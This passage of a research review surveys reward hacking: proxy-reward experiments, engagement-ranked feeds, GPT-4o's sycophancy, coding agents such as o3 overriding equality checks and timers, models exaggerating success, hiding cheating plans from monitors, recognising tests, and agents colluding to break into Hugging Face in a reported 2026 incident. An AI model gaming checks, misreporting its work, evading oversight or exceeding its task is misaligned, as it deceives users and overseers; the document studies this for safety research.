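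The researchers planted a flaw in each of three tasks. In one, half of the multiple-choice questions came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the proxy rewarded that answer. In another, the proxy rewarded agreement with a user's delusions, but only if the user trusted AI. In the last, the model had to link two words through common phrases and then criticise its own answer. Another model graded the whole reply, including the criticism. If the model linked "deep" to "nowhere" through "down" and admitted that "down nowhere" is not a standard phrase, the grader might give it a lower score than if it had insisted that every link was sound.

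Optimising the instructions usually increased the cheating and lowered the true reward. This shows that over-optimisation doesn't require reinforcement learning, as Gao and colleagues had also shown with best-of-n sampling.

Instructions have the advantage of being readable. Those that led to frequent cheating usually described the cheat in plain language, whereas models that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning mentioned it less consistently in their written reasoning. Biddulph and Carroll also used a language model to delete the offending instructions, which lowered the proxy reward, raised the true reward and kept some of the legitimate improvement.

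The conditions were favourable, however. Biddulph and Carroll chose cheats that models can carry out without step-by-step reasoning, and so have little reason to write down. In most runs they asked the second model to look for cheats, because it seemed reluctant to suggest them. They also told the instruction-editing model which cheat to remove, whereas a developer who doesn't know about a flaw would first have to spot it in the text.

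In two of the three tasks, no set of instructions earned as much proxy reward as reinforcement learning. Another model also supplied part of the true reward for two tasks. The judges that identified cheating and descriptions of it agreed with human annotators on 88% of labels in a check. The method still looks useful for finding flaws in a reward before anyone trains on it, because it needed 20 to 160 times fewer attempts at the task than reinforcement learning.

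### Model size and capability

Pan and colleagues' results suggested that larger models would exploit faulty rewards more, but the train tasks gave almost the opposite result. GPT-5 took a shortcut on 4 of 1,000 tasks. The smaller GPT-5 mini did so on more than 80 at its highest reasoning setting, and GPT-5 nano, smaller still, did so on 368. GPT-5 also solved half of the hardest tasks properly, while nano solved 3%, and a model that can find the real rule has less need for a shortcut.

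Greater size reduced the number of shortcuts, but more reasoning increased it. GPT-5 mini took no shortcuts at its lowest reasoning setting and 32 at its medium one. It also solved more tasks properly at each higher setting, so the extra reasoning helped it find both rules and shortcuts. Greater capability can therefore increase or reduce shortcut-taking, depending on whether it helps more with the task or with the shortcut.

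The type of model seems to matter at least as much as its size. After training on the examples from o4-mini, Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters learned to cheat on most Countdown problems, but an 8-billion-parameter Llama model almost never did. In EleutherAI's tests, the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS cheated unprompted far more often than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that differences in earlier training may explain why some models were less likely to learn to cheat.

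Most of the language models that these researchers trained by reinforcement learning had 14 billion parameters or fewer, though Biddulph and Carroll's had 30 billion. The researchers chose small models partly because they had to repeat the training many times. Large commercial models may be better at both honest work and finding loopholes, and results from small models don't show which improvement will matter more.

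## Observed behaviour of deployed systems and production models

A company that runs a chatbot or a social network has no gold reward to compare with the score it optimises. It discovers a faulty proxy only when someone inspects the system's behaviour, users complain or the system does damage. All of these can miss cases, so the confirmed cases are a minimum count. Their causes are often disputed, because companies tend to change several things at once and rarely publish what happens when they change only one.

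METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests how many cases of cheating a search can miss. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, looked for cheating in one set of runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It examined unusually high scores and also had a language model read the runs. The score check found three cases and the language model found four, including two that the score check also found. If the methods were independent, this overlap would suggest about 3 × 4 / 2 = 6 cases in total, one more than the five METR found. The real total could be higher, because subtle cheating is likely to escape both methods.

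### Cases collected from researchers

*AI Finds A Way*, the source of the NetHack and StarCraft cases described earlier, records such observations. Dharna and colleagues gathered 26 cases representing the work of more than 100 researchers. For 16 of them, the researchers gave new first-hand accounts. The rest came from publications and interviews, and the team sometimes asked the researchers for more details.

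Some cases are successes, such as an algorithm that designed quantum optics experiments that had seemed impossible. Others are systems that gamed their reward or escaped the limits of their environment. One game-playing agent sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside the game to feign success. Dharna and colleagues also include cases from models trained on internet text, and argue that greater capability can make the old failures worse.

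Dharna and colleagues mostly left out staged tests, in which experimenters set up a situation to see whether a model will deceive or blackmail someone. That makes their collection better evidence that such behaviour occurs when nobody is looking for it. But people remember and retell surprises, so a collection of anecdotes leaves out proxies that worked as planned, as well as failures that nobody noticed. Dharna and colleagues conclude that unexpected behaviour is commonplace in modern AI. Their cases show that it takes many forms, but not how common it is, because there is no count of the projects where nothing odd happened.

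### Engagement as a proxy for what people want

A social network can't directly measure how much its users value the posts they see, but it can record clicks, likes, replies and time spent, known together as engagement. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement. This kind of ranking need not involve reinforcement learning, but picking the few highest-scoring posts from a large pool optimises for the score in much the same way as best-of-n sampling.

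Suppose a social network counts a reply as worth ten likes. A pleasant post has a 10% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.1 + 10 × 0.005 = 0.15. An infuriating post has a 2% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.02 + 10 × 0.03 = 0.32 and ranks above the pleasant one in the feed.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared this kind of ranking with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each user: the first ten the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets together and asked the user whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

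Overall, users rated the algorithm's tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher than those in the chronological feed, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 lower than the chronological feed's political tweets. If ratings followed a bell curve, the algorithm's average tweet would be rated higher than about 52% of chronological tweets, and its average political tweet higher than about 43% of chronological political tweets. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the other political side (by 0.24).

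Twitter's experiments found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking, so the ranking raised the proxy but barely changed users' stated satisfaction. If users' answers are the true reward and the chronological feed is the base policy, Twitter's algorithm was reward hacking on political tweets, but not overall, under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

But users' answers are also a proxy. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the same tweets by stated preference, anger and partisanship fell, but mostly because the new ranking removed tweets from the other political side and tweets attacking the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People may sincerely want a feed that is bad for public debate. The study could re-rank only about 20 tweets per person, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall.

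A later audit suggests that replies are one source of the mismatch. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues surveyed 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) on 19 personal values, such as humility and hedonism. According to Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026), the algorithm was more likely to promote posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them.

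404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that replies made up only 6.8% of users' interactions, but it was through replies that users engaged with posts that clashed with their values, often to argue. The algorithm seemed to learn more from replies than from more common reactions. The study was observational, so it couldn't isolate the effect of replies, but X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, agreed that predicted replies had been the largest contributor to ragebait (posts that provoke anger). He said that X had since given predicted replies 15 times the weight when the post came from a friend, and that this had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude. If so, X greatly improved its proxy without giving up on engagement.

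Randomised experiments give better evidence of cause. In one experiment, researchers assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans on the social network Bluesky to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election (Northwestern University, 2026). Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling* reports that the engagement-based feed amplified toxic content and made users think politics was more polarised. A feed designed to reduce the influence of extreme users cut divisive content and increased people's enjoyment of the site.

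A company might still prefer the engagement feed. In another experiment, researchers hid toxic posts from people using Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025) reports that daily time spent on Facebook fell by about 9%, and that users saw and clicked on fewer advertisements there. An index of engagement across the three sites fell slightly, by 0.054 standard deviations. Engagement may therefore be a good proxy for advertising income even where it is a poor one for users' satisfaction, so whether the algorithm counts as reward hacking depends on whether we take the company's goal or the users' goal as the true reward.

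Users can state their goals more directly if a site lets them. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) let people set how much weight their feeds gave to different values, in experiments with 141 and 250 participants. The resulting feeds matched users' values and differed substantially from the engagement-based ones. A network that adopted these controls would still need to find out whether people are happier with their feeds after a year.

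### User ratings and a flattering chatbot

In April 2025, OpenAI added user ratings to the training of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and had to withdraw the updated model within days. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of the episode.

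OpenAI trains its chat models on a weighted combination of rewards for being correct, helpful, safe and so on. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

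OpenAI hasn't published its reward weights, but invented numbers show how changing them can favour flattery. Suppose someone asks for an opinion of a bad business plan. An honest answer gets 1.0 from the main reward and 0.4 from user ratings, while a flattering one gets 0.7 and 0.9. If user ratings have a weight of 0.2, the honest answer wins by 1.08 to 0.88. If they have the same weight as the main reward, the flattering answer wins by 1.6 to 1.4, even though neither reward has become less accurate.

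OpenAI's tests before the release didn't reveal the problem. The model did well on standard evaluations, none of which measured flattery. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it shared the main weakness of the new reward. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the positive results from users. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April.

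This is good evidence that a production system can drift towards what its proxy favours, and that a company can miss the drift when its test uses a similar proxy. It is weaker evidence that user ratings were the main cause, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and the same update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and noted that no single default personality could suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

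In early 2026, several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI traced this to a reward model it had built to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality, according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The reward model happened to score answers higher if they mentioned such creatures. Models trained with it learned to mention them, and OpenAI then used their answers to train new models, which spread the habit. The mentions did little harm and were easy to spot. If the reward model had slightly favoured overconfident answers instead, the problem might have lasted much longer.

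### Cheating on coding tasks

Cheating is easier to confirm in code than in conversation because programmers can inspect the code and the instructions that produced it. METR found many examples when it tested OpenAI's model o3 in 2025. In one task, o3 was asked to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring system had already calculated, and returned it. The program also disabled part of the timing process, so it appeared to finish almost instantly. In another run, o3 changed the test computer's equality check so that any answer would seem to match the correct one.

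o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of about 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that the difference arose partly because o3 could read the whole scoring program on RE-Bench, which made it easier to bypass and may have suggested the idea. RE-Bench tasks may also be harder. A single "cheating rate" for a model therefore means little without a description of the tasks.

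o3 often seemed to know that it was cheating, whereas the boat in CoastRunners had no concept of a race. After o3 had planned the trick with the graphics chip, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, however, it reliably defended what it had done. Asking it not to cheat made little difference. In 20 attempts at one task under each wording, it planned to cheat 16 times with the original instructions, 16 times when told not to cheat and 19 times when told to use only methods the designer probably intended. With so few attempts, these differences could be due to chance.

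METR points out that models get no reward for doing well on its evaluations, so o3's cheating there is evidence of habits it learned earlier, presumably in training on similar tasks. Strictly speaking, this isn't reward hacking, although METR follows common usage in calling it that. People paid to get high scores on the same tasks had a similar incentive, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a comparable way.

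OpenAI had seen such cheating during training, where it did earn reward. Rogero quotes reasoning that Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published in March 2025, in which a model planned to make a checking function always return "true". If developers have a second model read this reasoning and lower the reward whenever it reveals a plan to cheat, the model being trained can learn to hide its plans and keep cheating. METR therefore warns that if obvious cheating disappeared, developers would need to check more carefully for the subtle kind.

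One experiment came close to testing whether a model is a reward optimiser in Turner's sense. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, further trained o3 on assumptions about what users and developers wanted and what the grading program would reward. They then tested what o3 did when these conflicted. According to Rogero, o3 strongly favoured what the grader would reward, and did so more as its training progressed. This makes it harder to explain all of o3's cheating as simply trying to finish the task, though the conflict was artificial.

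Coding agents also cheat in ordinary work. Transluce, a research group, examined real conversations between programmers and coding agents for cases where the agent exaggerated its success or weakened the checks on its work. Rogero reports that both were common, and that nearly 2% of the conversations contained a flagrant or highly consequential case. An agent that falsely says it has fixed a bug may have learned to do so from a faulty reward, but the conversations alone are not enough evidence of that.

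### From cheating to other misconduct

A faulty reward in one kind of task may also affect how a model behaves elsewhere. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They trained a model in coding environments from Anthropic's production training where they knew it could cheat. They had first told the model about possible cheats, so the study doesn't show how often a model would discover them unaided.

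The model learned to cheat and also became much more likely to deceive people, interfere with monitoring and sabotage safety research, although training had not rewarded these other behaviours. According to Rogero's summary, later training on human feedback removed the misconduct from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who tested the model only in conversation would have thought the problem was solved.

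One surprising remedy, which the researchers call inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but this led to far less misconduct of other kinds. A plausible explanation is that a model that cheats against its instructions also learns to disregard what people want, whereas a model that cheats with permission is following instructions.

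Researchers still understand poorly why the remedy works, and Rogero notes that later work found gaps in it. It also doesn't stop the model from cheating, which is a problem for a user who wants working code, even if the model otherwise behaves well. Anthropic's researchers recommend it as one safeguard among several. It may be most useful for limiting the damage from loopholes that a developer hasn't yet found.

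A small fault in a proxy matters more when the misconduct it rewards spreads to other tasks. Most of the theory in earlier sections measures how much true reward an agent loses on the task it was trained for. If cheating on coding tests also makes a model more likely to deceive its users, a designer who counts only the losses on coding tasks will underestimate the harm.

### Rates in 2026

Developers publish some cheating rates in system cards, the reports they release with new models. One kind of test gives a model a problem with no legitimate solution. Any pass must involve cheating, so no one has to judge, as they would with an ordinary test, whether the model passed honestly.

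Anthropic used such problems for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of that system card, gives these rates, including some for an older model:

| Impossible task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding, with an instruction not to cheat | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using ordinary software | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Using ordinary software, with an instruction not to cheat | 31.6% | 3.8% |

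The newer model cheated less in every case and seems to have followed the instruction better. These rates don't predict how often either model cheats in normal use, because most users don't give models impossible tasks.

Cheating rates from tests of other models and tasks are hard to compare. METR found that Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one set of coding tasks. In June 2026, the software company Cursor had an AI auditor examine 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a standard benchmark, and the auditor judged that the model had looked up a known solution in 63% of the successful ones. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that 16% of successful runs on METR's hardest tasks involved cheating, and that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents overstepped their tasks, deceived their operators or both. METR's *June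 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the incidents came from published reports, private reports by companies and METR's own tests, so the total partly reflects what companies chose to disclose.

These studies also disagree on whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero cites two that found they generally do, with exceptions for GPT models in one and Claude models in the other, and a third that found the opposite. METR reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on one set of software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested, and METR did not consider the results a robust measure of Sol's ability. Cheating can therefore distort the capability measurements that researchers need to work out how capability and cheating are related.

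*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on an unfinished benchmark, and almost never in most of the benchmark's environments. Claude Opus 5.5, the next most honest model, cheated in about 30%. The environments contain deliberate temptations to cheat, and Fable 5.2 seems to have learned to recognise them. In one where it did cheat, adding a line that described the environment as a test of agents' behaviour reduced its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

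Fable 5.2 cheated on an ordinary benchmark task that happened to have flaws. peralice describes these results as very tentative, since they came from a couple of days' work. If they hold up, part of the improvement comes from the model recognising tests, and cheating rates measured on obvious tests will understate cheating elsewhere.

Anthropic's own measurements also support this. The November 2026 system card for the closely related Claude Mythos 5.2 describes an audit in which investigators examined the model's internal activity as well as its words. In 43% of the transcripts, they found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped what it did, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card gives little idea of whether this awareness made the model behave better or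 worse, or by how much.

In its September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It cited greater uncertainty after companies disclosed incidents involving models' behaviour during cybersecurity evaluations.

### The July 2026 break-in

The most serious of these incidents began in July 2026, when OpenAI tested thousands of AI agents on a cybersecurity benchmark. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. Roughly 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the three investigators found in six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt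 for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

The agents were trying to pass the benchmark, and many had concluded that their tasks were impossible. According to the investigators, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark was scored, and less to steal answers. In their written reasoning, the agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they thought it would help the whole group to cheat and because they tended to help one another.

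The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, which is far better evidence of motive than behaviour alone. But they couldn't question the main model involved. They also had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues caught several of its errors and expect there were others. They also worry that it described the attackers too charitably.

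The agents may have gone so far because OpenAI gave them impossible tasks and a crude verifier, which left cheating as the only way to score. The investigation supports the part about impossible tasks. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be broken into by the required method. Wijk and colleagues found that impossible tasks led agents to search widely for ways to cheat.

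The attack itself is harder to blame on the verifier. The agents had already worked out how to produce the benchmark's answers without solving the tasks. They kept going because they wrongly believed the scorer would also check their transcripts and reject dishonestly obtained answers. If they had thought it checked only the answer, they would have had much less reason to attack anyone.

A crude verifier could still have contributed earlier, by rewarding dishonest answers in training until cheating became a habit. There is some support for this. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and Rogero argues that OpenAI strengthened the behaviour by continuing to train models that were successfully exploiting its systems. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour, so the verifier's role remains an inference. An agent given an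 impossible task also doesn't have to cheat, since it can stop and report the problem. Designers could encourage this by giving agents a formal way to report broken tasks and rewarding accurate reports.

The limits on specifying a true reward explain little about this case, because the attack was plainly wrong and a language model used to check the plan could have flagged it. OpenAI needed to run that check while the agents were working and act on the result before the agents reached Hugging Face.

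## Experiments on training with an incomplete reward

A designer who can't write down the true reward can limit how far training pursues the proxy, have the system treat the proxy as uncertain evidence, collect more judgements during training, or reward something else. Some of these remedies add information about the goal, and the others limit the damage that missing information can do.

### Penalties for leaving a trusted policy

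Developers usually penalise a policy for unusual actions, but the theorem on correlated proxies suggests penalising it for reaching unusual states. Laidlaw and colleagues tested both penalties in simulators where they knew the true reward.

Nobody can count visits to every state in a realistic simulator, so the experiments used a second neural network, called a discriminator, trained to tell the new policy's behaviour from the trusted base policy's. Suppose the discriminator is trained on equal amounts of both and learns that 90% of the examples with a certain blood glucose level come from the new policy. This means the new policy reaches that level about nine times as often as the base policy, and the penalty for being there is proportional to that ratio. Training alternates between updating the discriminator and updating the policy.

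The traffic task, described earlier, used average speed as the proxy. In the pandemic task, the policy set the level of lockdown, and the proxy left out the political cost. In the glucose task, the proxy was the cost of treatment and the true reward was the patient's health; Pan and colleagues had chosen the reverse. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, in thousands for traffic and glucose. Numbers closer to zero are better.

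| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, penalty for unusual actions (KL) | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Proxy, penalty for unusual states and actions (χ²) | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Both penalties prevented the disastrous results of training on the proxy alone. In the glucose task, the penalty for unusual states and actions also achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward, while the penalty for unusual actions alone achieved none. In the pandemic task, the better penalty achieved only 11%, and no penalty could have supplied the political cost that the proxy left out.

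In the glucose task, the base policy imitated a controller with clinically tuned settings, so staying close to it meant staying close to sensible treatment. But the designer can't tell from the base policy which departures would be improvements, and still relies on the proxy for that.

Laidlaw and colleagues also trained a chatbot, using a large reward model as the gold reward. The base policy's gold reward was 16.37, which fell to 9.16 after training on the proxy alone. Training with the usual KL penalty gave 16.81, and training with the χ² penalty gave 16.94. They didn't train a chatbot on the gold reward for comparison because they had found that it too could be hacked with enough optimisation.

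These results somewhat overstate how well the penalties would work in practice, because the researchers tried several strengths for each penalty and reported the one that gave the highest true reward. A designer without the true reward would have to guess the strength. A guess is more likely to be good enough for the penalties on unusual states, which worked well over a wider range of strengths.

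### Preparing for the worst true reward

Liu and colleagues built a more cautious version. They imagine an opponent who sees the policy and chooses, from all possible true rewards with a given correlation to the proxy, the one on which the policy does worst. Training looks for the policy that does best against this opponent. They found a formula for the opponent's choice, so the computer doesn't have to search for it.

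In the glucose task, the worst-case reward, measured in standard deviations, was −27.5 under Laidlaw and colleagues' method and −1.7 under the new one. Much of this gain came from training the discriminator for longer, which Liu and colleagues had also done. The same change improved the older method's worst case to −8.8. The longer training raised the total time from about 7 hours to 37 in the glucose task and from 5 hours to 10 in the traffic task.

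Preparing for the worst case can lower performance in the case that occurs. On the true reward for traffic, the older method scored −666 and the new one −750, compared with −1,004 for the base policy. The older method also did slightly better in the chatbot task. In the pandemic task, the new method scored −11.0 and the older one −12.8, which was worse than the base policy's −12.0. A third version assumed that the true reward was a weighted sum of the same quantities as the proxy, with unknown weights. It scored −9.9, the best of the three, even though the true reward also included the political cost, which made the assumption wrong.

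The designer must also guess the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. Liu and colleagues chose the value that gave the best worst-case result, which doesn't require knowing the true reward. With an assumed correlation of 0.3 or 0.4, the traffic policy comfortably beat the base policy, but with 0.5 it scored −1,034, slightly worse than making no change. The worst-case figures also leave out any states that the base policy never visits.

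### Stopping early

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty raised the gold reward no more than stopping training early did. Early stopping is simple, but someone has to know when to stop. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) measured how much early stopping achieves when an expert can check whether it is time to stop.

Ye and Benton trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to write short stories. Another copy of Qwen3-8B graded the stories, and its grades were the proxy reward. Claude Opus 4.1, a much stronger model, stood in for a human expert, and its scores were the gold reward. Opus scored a sample of stories every 50 to 100 training steps. When these scores began to fall, Ye and Benton stopped training and kept the previous version of the trained model.

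Early stopping achieved 8% of the improvement that came from training directly on the expert's scores. In a second task, where Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI safety experiments and Claude Opus 4.5 was the expert, it achieved 39%. Early stopping avoided the decline, but the best stopping point varied between runs that differed only in their random seed, so a designer can't find it once and reuse it.

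### Treating the proxy as evidence

With penalties and early stopping, the agent still treats the proxy as a literal statement of the goal. In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design, in which a robot instead treats the proxy as evidence about what its designer wanted. The robot assumes only that the proxy led to good behaviour in the environments the designer had in mind.

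Suppose a designer trains a delivery robot on a map with two routes, one over 10 squares of dirt and one over 6 squares of grass. The proxy reward deducts 1 point for each square of dirt and 3 for each square of grass, so the robot takes the dirt route, losing 10 points instead of 18. The true reward could be the same as the proxy, or it could deduct only 1 point for each square of grass, in which case the grass route would have been better, losing only 6 points.

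Inverse reward design assumes that the probability of choosing a proxy is proportional to the exponential of the true reward that results from it. If the designer could only have chosen between a proxy that leads to the dirt route and one that leads to the grass route, the chance of choosing the first is

- 1/(1 + e⁻⁸), or 99.97%, if grass really costs 3
- 1/(1 + e⁴), or 1.8%, if grass really costs 1.

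A robot that began by considering the two true rewards equally likely is now 98% sure that grass is worse than dirt.

The designer then sends the robot somewhere with lava. The training map had no lava and the designer never thought about it, so the proxy deducts nothing for crossing it. A robot that takes the proxy literally walks straight through. With inverse reward design, the robot takes into account that a penalty for lava could not have affected its route in training. Every possible penalty explains the designer's choice equally well, so the robot keeps its initial belief about lava.

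Suppose the robot initially assigns a 10% probability to a penalty of 100 points per square of lava and a 90% probability to a penalty of 1 point. Crossing two squares of lava then has an expected penalty of 2 × (0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1) = 21.8 points, so the robot takes a detour across 10 squares of dirt instead. If it assigned the higher penalty a probability of only 1%, the expected penalty would be about 4 points and it would cross the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made their robot more cautious by having it plan for the worst reward among those it considered plausible. In their simulations, it entered lava much less often than a robot that followed the proxy literally.

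The robot gains no information about lava this way. It does learn where the proxy is uninformative, which the proxy alone can't show.

### An assistant that stays unsure of the goal

A robot that is unsure what its owner wants also has a reason to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed this idea in 2016, in a model where a person and a robot work towards the same reward but only the person knows what it is.

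Suppose a household robot finds a pile of papers. There is a 60% chance that they are rubbish, in which case throwing them away is worth 1, and a 40% chance that the owner needs them, in which case it is worth −2. Throwing them away has an expected value of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, while leaving them is worth 0. Asking the owner first is worth 0.6, minus a penalty for the interruption, because the robot will throw the papers away only if the owner says they are rubbish.

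This reason to ask disappears as the robot becomes confident. If it is 99% sure that the papers are rubbish, throwing them away is worth 0.97 and asking is worth at most 0.99, so the robot won't ask if it calculates that interrupting someone would lower the value by more than 0.02. If its confidence is misplaced and the papers include a tax return, it will throw the return away without asking. When the robot does ask, it has to make some assumptions about how people make mistakes in order to interpret their answers.

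Unlike inverse reward design alone, this approach can give the robot information that wasn't in the proxy, because the robot also learns from the owner's answers.

### Discounting uncertain rewards

A simpler way to use uncertainty is to value an action less when estimates of its worth disagree. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, scores each action as

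μ / (1 + λ(ασₘ + βσₕ))

Here μ is the average of several estimates of the action's value, σₘ is the spread of those estimates, and σₕ is the spread of ratings from simulated human annotators. With Singha's settings of λ = 2 and α = β = 0.5, the formula divides the average by 1 + σₘ + σₕ. An action with an average value of 8 and spreads of 2 and 1 scores 8/4 = 2. An action with an average value of 4 and spreads of 0.2 and 0.1 scores about 3.1, so the agent prefers the second action.

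One test used a 10-by-10 grid with a goal worth 10 points and three trap squares. Each trap gave 4 points of observed reward, but the designer wanted the agent to avoid them. Over the last 100 episodes of training, a standard algorithm visited the traps about 4,290 times and the new method visited them 274 times, 93.6% fewer. Training with the new method took two to three times the computing resources.

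The agent seems to have avoided the traps partly by no longer pursuing the goal. It lost 0.1 points per step and an episode lasted at most 80 steps, so an agent that reached the goal every time would have averaged at least 2 points. Singha's agent averaged 1.23, including any points from traps. Singha attributes this low average to the agent's avoidance of the traps, but that can't fully explain it.

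The simulated annotators also made the problem easier than it would be with real people. According to the paper's appendix, each one reported the true reward plus random noise, and one was five times as noisy at the traps as elsewhere, so the annotators disagreed more at the traps by design. A designer could have recovered the true reward by averaging enough of their ratings. Averaging may not work with real raters, because they can all agree and still be wrong.

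One more encouraging result doesn't depend on the annotators. On a smaller grid, discounting by the spread of the agent's own estimates reduced trap visits from about 16 per episode to 4. But Singha acknowledges that these estimates can converge on the same wrong value because they all came from the same faulty reward. Liu and colleagues saw little benefit from a related method in their chatbot task. Averaging five reward models, trained on the same preferences and differing only in their random seeds, raised the gold reward from 15.97 to 16.12, while Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty raised it to 16.51.

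A more general objection to these methods is that the designer needs a list of possible true rewards and a starting probability for each, and nobody has a reliable way to produce either. The methods therefore still depend on information about the goal that the designer lacks. In the lava example, the robot's decision depended on whether it started with a 10% or a 1% probability that lava was dangerous, and the proxy reward couldn't be used to determine which was right. If the list had included no reward under which lava was dangerous, even the most cautious planning would have sent the robot across.

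Despite this objection, training on one proxy as if it were correct is not a better choice. It amounts to using a list of possible rewards with a single entry at 100% probability, which is almost always wrong. Even a rough list can prevent some mistakes if it includes the dangerous possibilities. But using a realistic list takes a lot of computation, and developers have not widely adopted these methods.

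### Collecting feedback during training

Ye and Benton used early stopping as the first step of a loop. They trained the policy against the proxy, stopped when the expert's scores fell, collected the expert's written comments on the policy's latest answers, updated the proxy and continued training. The comments therefore covered the kinds of answers the policy had just learned to write, where the old proxy was least reliable.

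The first experiments updated the proxy by changing only its instructions. A strong model read the expert's comments and wrote a rubric, which the grader followed. For the stories, this method achieved up to 35% of the possible improvement with about 3,000 expert assessments, one-fiftieth of the number needed to train directly on the expert's scores. Nearly all the gain came before the second rewrite. For the experiment plans, rubrics also achieved about 35%, which was no better than early stopping alone.

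Changing the grader's parameters worked much better. Ye and Benton trained the grader to reproduce the expert's comments and scores, and repeated the training at fixed intervals without waiting for the expert's scores to fall.

| Task | Share of possible improvement | Expert assessments, compared with direct training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | about 80% | as few as one-twentieth |
| Stories | 100% | one-third |
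| Experiment plans | 100% | one-tenth |

The written comments were essential. When Ye and Benton trained a grader to predict only the scores, the policy over-optimised it within 200 steps of every update, even though that grader had learned from as many assessments as the most successful one. A grader trained on the comments without the scores did as well as one trained on both. Unlike a score of 62, a comment such as "the ending contradicts the first scene" shows what to change and applies to many stories.

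Even one-twentieth of the assessments is a lot of work, roughly 7,500 for the stories. At 20 minutes each, they would take a person 2,500 hours, which is feasible for a company but not for a single specialist. Choosing carefully which answers the expert assesses might reduce the number. Ye and Benton tried choosing those on which the proxy was most inconsistent or disagreed most with the expert, but new grader instructions based on these answers gave no better results than those based on random choices.

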